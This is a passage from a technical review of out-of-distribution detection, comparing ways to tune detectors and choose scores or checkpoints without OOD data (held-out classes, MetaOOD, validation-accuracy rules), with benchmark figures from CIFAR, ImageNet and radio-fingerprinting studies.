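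To restore the lost directions, Yang and colleagues removed from the features of a frozen DINOv2 the directions that separate the classes, then trained each network to predict what remained as well as the class labels. Adding this target raised the average effective rank from 60 to 84 and lowered the Mahalanobis FPR95 from 25.6% to 13.9% on other domains. On held-out classes from the same domain, which are much harder to detect, FPR95 fell from 70.1% to 59.1%.

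The gain may come from what DINOv2 has learned about other kinds of images rather than from the higher rank. The waste network's average rank fell from 79.0 to 64.9, so the method does not always raise the rank. A control that raised the rank without a teacher like DINOv2, for example with the entropy penalty of Harun and colleagues, could separate the two explanations.

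## Ways to choose a detector or checkpoint without out-of-distribution data

Which score works best depends on both the network and the novel inputs, but nobody has seen those inputs yet. An engineer may have to choose which score to use with a finished network, how to set that score's parameters, and which checkpoint to use with a given score. MetaOOD uses past benchmark results to choose a score, but it needs a description of the novel inputs. Classes withheld from a network's training can replace OOD examples when setting parameters, and tests on images and radio signals support this. The most widely tested rule for choosing a checkpoint is to keep the one with the best validation accuracy, though most of those tests used networks trained with wrong labels.

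### How much the stand-in dataset matters

Benchmarks usually make such choices with a validation set of OOD images, which they assume the engineer has. OpenOOD sets detector parameters on images from TinyImageNet for CIFAR networks and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet networks. It also uses these datasets for testing, so the validation images resemble some of the test images more closely than an engineer could expect in practice. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also uses an OOD validation set for most detectors.

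A dataset used as a stand-in for the real out-of-distribution data can favour the wrong detector. *MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the AUROC of 11 detectors on a network trained on CIFAR-100. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the energy score does best with 0.939, while OpenMax, which compares an input's logits with the typical logits of each class, reaches only 0.813. On the house numbers of SVHN, OpenMax does best with 0.937, and energy drops to 0.725. An engineer who used MNIST to choose between the two would pick energy, whose AUROC on SVHN is 0.21 lower than OpenMax's.

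Tuning on stand-in data can also favour the wrong parameters. ReAct replaces every feature above a threshold τ with τ before computing the energy score. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is the sum of three features, and that a higher score means a more familiar input. A familiar input has the features (2, 2, 2) and a stand-in for novel inputs has (9, 0, 0). Without clipping, the stand-in scores 9 and the familiar input scores 6, so the stand-in looks more familiar. With τ = 2 the stand-in scores 2 and the familiar input 6, and with τ = 1 they score 1 and 3, so both thresholds separate the two inputs. But a different novel input with the features (1, 1, 1) scores 3 at either threshold. At τ = 1 this equals the familiar input's score, so that threshold fails to separate them, and testing on the stand-in would not have revealed the failure.

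Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several detectors using different datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark as stand-ins for the unavailable OOD data. The choice of stand-in affected FPR95 enough to change the detectors' ranking on both a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18.

A detector tuned on stand-in data can fail even when that data comes from the same source as the novel inputs it later meets. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, trained a network to recognize three radio base stations by small irregularities in their signals. The novel inputs were signals from a fourth station, recorded on two days. They tuned PLF, a detector with seven parameters, on the signals from the second day. PLF then had an AUROC of 0.450, worse than chance, and an FPR95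 of 99.5% on the signals from the first day. ReAct, which has one parameter, still reached an AUROC of 0.876.

### Tuning on held-out classes

Trucks are OOD inputs for a network that has never seen a truck. Mondal and colleagues use this to tune a detector with nothing but the original training set:

1. Set aside M randomly chosen classes and train a network of the same architecture on the others. Repeat this for N different random choices.
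2. For each of these networks, draw S tuning sets that mix images from its training classes with images from the classes it has not seen.
3. Search for the detector parameters φ with the highest average AUROC,

A(φ) = (1/(N × S)) × the sum over i and j of AUROC(φ; network i, tuning set j).

4. Do this for several values of M, draw new tuning sets, and keep the M and φ with the highest average.
5. Use φ with the original network, which has learned all the classes.

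Averaging over many choices of classes keeps the parameters from depending on the peculiarities of one choice, such as how trucks differ from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. The main drawback is having to train more networks. CIFAR-10 requires 50 extra networks, with ten random choices for each M from one to five. ImageNet requires 30, with five choices for each M from 50 to 300 in steps of 50.

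Step 4 compares AUROCs from different tasks, so the procedure could choose a value of M just because its held-out classes are easier to detect. The effect seems small, because for PLF on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average AUROC on the real OOD test datasets ranged from 0.851 to 0.873 across the six values of M. The procedure chose 150 classes, which gave 0.864.

### Detectors with few and many parameters

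Mondal and colleagues compared held-out classes with two synthetic stand-ins that also need no OOD data. One consists of images of random noise. The other consists of adversarial images, which are ID images with every pixel shifted slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss. They tested ReAct, kNN and three other detectors. ASH sets small features to zero, while VRA and PLF apply a more flexible function to each feature than ReAct does. These are AUROCs averaged over six OOD datasets for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and over five for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

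| Detector | Parameters | CIFAR-100, noise | CIFAR-100, adversarial | CIFAR-100, held-out classes | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, adversarial | ImageNet, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 0.768 | 0.792 | 0.807 | 0.872 | 0.850 | 0.866 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.790 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 0.884 |
| kNN | 1 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.816 | 0.714 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.823 | 0.832 | 0.852 |
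| PLF | 7 | 0.676 | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.864 |

For VRA and PLF, held-out classes give the best average on both datasets. For detectors with one parameter, the three methods are often close, although noise does badly for kNN on ImageNet. (The paper's text credits held-out classes with the best PLF result on all five ImageNet test datasets for this network, but its table shows three.)

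Random noise may be good enough for choosing settings when there are few options. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses it to choose among 32 combinations of three settings and reports state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10. VRA also has three parameters, but the search can set them to almost any value, which leaves more room to fit the noise.

With held-out classes, PLF does worse than kNN on CIFAR-100 and worse than ASH on ImageNet, despite its extra parameters. An engineer could therefore avoid much of the tuning problem by using a simpler detector, but would still have to pick the right one, because kNN is the best of the five on CIFAR-100 and the worst on ImageNet.

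Held-out classes resemble the remaining training classes, so they are near OOD data. Mondal and colleagues expect a detector tuned on such hard cases to handle far OOD data too, but their results only partly support this. Across five detectors and four training datasets, tuning on held-out classes gave a higher AUROC on near OOD data than tuning on OpenOOD's own stand-ins in 12 of 20 cases, but a lower one on far OOD data in 16 of 20. The largest drop on far OOD data was for PLF on ImageNet, from 0.953 to 0.919. Part of that drop may occur because OpenOOD's stand-in and one of the three far test datasets both come from OpenImage-O.

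In the radio experiment, the method set aside two of six classes, where each class was one station on one day. It raised PLF's AUROC on the first day's signals from 0.450 to 0.932 but barely changed it on the second day's (0.758 against 0.757). Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the second day's signals have features that overlap more with those of the known stations, which tuning cannot fix.

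### Choosing a score with MetaOOD

MetaOOD chooses among 11 detectors, including the maximum softmax probability, energy, ODIN, Mahalanobis, kNN and OpenMax. It assumes that a detector that did well on similar datasets will do well again:

1. Measure the AUROC of every detector on many benchmark pairs, each made up of an ID and an OOD dataset.
2. Describe each dataset and detector in a few sentences, and use a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, an embedding. The text for CIFAR-10 names its ten classes and gives the image size.
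3. Train a regression model, made of many decision trees, to predict a detector's performance from the embeddings.
4. For a new pair of datasets, predict the performance of all 11 detectors and choose the best.

In one split, the past results came from CIFAR-10 with OOD datasets such as SVHN and Places365. Each test pair combined CIFAR-100, ImageNet or FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) with an OOD dataset from a second group. Similar splits brought the total to 24 test pairs. Qin and colleagues compared MetaOOD with 11 other ways to choose, including random choice, averaging all detectors and asking GPT-4o mini. MetaOOD had the best average rank, and its advantage over each alternative was statistically significant (p-values from below 0.0001 to 0.036).

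Of these alternatives, always using OpenMax is the hardest to rule out, because the evidence that MetaOOD beats a fixed choice is weak. GPT-4o mini recommended OpenMax for every pair, and OpenMax also had the best overall record. MetaOOD's advantages over GPT-4o mini and over always using the detector with the best past average each have a p-value of 0.018, but a standard correction for 11 comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.005. The 24 pairs also share networks and OOD datasets, so they are not independent.

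The published AUROCs also suggest that selecting a detector could gain little on photographs. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with the five OOD datasets of the second group, OpenMax is on average only 0.008 below the best of the 11 detectors. On FashionMNIST, the Mahalanobis score beats OpenMax by an average of 0.075. A selector could therefore gain most by choosing a different detector for this one unusual dataset.

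Qin and colleagues state that they used no test dataset to train the selector. But Textures is in both the training and test groups of OOD datasets, so the selector could learn from past results which detectors work well on it.

MetaOOD needs past results on labelled OOD benchmarks and a description of the OOD dataset. An engineer who does not know what the novel inputs will be cannot write that description.

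MetaOOD uses no information about the network itself, so it would recommend the same detector for epoch 60 and epoch 100 of a run, even if the features had collapsed in between. An earlier version used statistics of the network's softmax outputs, along with colour and texture measurements of the images, but it chose worse detectors.

### Rules for choosing a checkpoint

Keeping the last checkpoint requires no OOD data, so any finished network's result on an OOD dataset is a fair test of this rule. For image classifiers, the loss in OOD detection relative to earlier checkpoints ranges from slight, as Haas and colleagues report, to clear, as in the runs of Zhu and colleagues.

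Text classifiers show a similar decline. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) fine-tuned three pretrained language models, including BERT, and measured detection at checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 iterations. Longer training made detection worse for every combination of score and model except one, with a larger effect on FPR95 than on AUROC. The paper recommends early stopping, but waiting for validation loss to rise would not have stopped training in time. The models had converged after 3,000 iterations, and their validation loss had still not risen after 20,000.

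The most broadly tested method is to choose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. In the study by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, this rule beat using the last checkpoint for almost all detectors, and the OOD test datasets did not influence the choice. But 18 of the 22 training sets contained wrong labels. The validation images (1,000 for each CIFAR dataset) had correct labels, so validation accuracy could show when a network started to memorize wrong ones.

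The rule is less reliable when the labels are correct. On CIFAR-10, it slightly helped the DenseNet of Zhu and colleagues but made their Wide-ResNet's FPR95 much worse under the energy score. The results were similar with ODIN, where the Wide-ResNet's FPR95 rose from 60.1% to 65.1%. But the Wide-ResNet's AUROC under the energy score improved from 0.877 to 0.881, so whether the rule helped depended on the measure as well as the network.

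Unleashing Mask brings a finished network back to a target training loss, but one could also stop an ordinary run when its loss reaches such a target. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on OOD datasets that had played no part in setting the target. They did, however, need a stand-in to decide how many weights to remove when estimating it:

| Training data | Stand-in | Weights removed | Target loss |
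|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 2.5% | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 3% | 1.20 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.4% | 0.6 |

Neither the share of weights nor the target loss carries over from one dataset to another. The target may not have to be exact, since targets below 0.6 also helped on ImageNet. But an engineer would still need a way to find a reasonable value for a new dataset without OOD images.

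Stopping training when neural collapse reaches a target level would require only training data once the target was set. None of these studies tested such a rule, and the findings of Haas and colleagues are discouraging because the amount of collapse did not identify the epoch at which a given network detects best. The target would also depend on the formula for NC1, and probably on the architecture.

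Other geometric measurements have been more successful at a different task, predicting how accurately a network will classify altered or newly collected images of its own classes. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) computes several summaries of a network's features at each checkpoint and chooses the checkpoint with the best value:

| Selection rule | Chosen epoch | Accuracy on shifted data |
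|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice | 199 | 89.75% |
| Torsion | 199 | 89.75% |
| GeoScore | 160 | 86.25% |
| Curvature | 60 | 71.25% |

The best checkpoint in this test was at epoch 199, the latest that any rule chose. Training to that epoch without using a rule would have matched torsion and beaten the other two rules. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) develops the approach with a learned score and tests it on 21 checkpoints of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, again judging the checkpoints by accuracy. A checkpoint that classifies shifted images well may not be good at rejecting new classes.

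Stopping rules also exist for unsupervised outlier detection. *GradStop* (2024) proposes one based on gradients, though it describes early stopping without labels as scarce. In that task, the training data already contains the outliers, so the course of training can provide information about them. A classifier's training data contains no novel inputs that could be used this way.

Held-out classes could also be used to choose a checkpoint. Mondal and colleagues already train many networks that each lack some classes. An engineer could save checkpoints of these networks, measure detection of the missing classes at every epoch, average the curves over the networks, and train the final network to the best epoch. Mondal and colleagues tune only detector parameters, so this use remains to be tested. It could also choose too late an epoch for far OOD data. Longer training improved detection of near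 OOD data for the normalized ResNet-18 of Haas and colleagues but worsened detection of SVHN.
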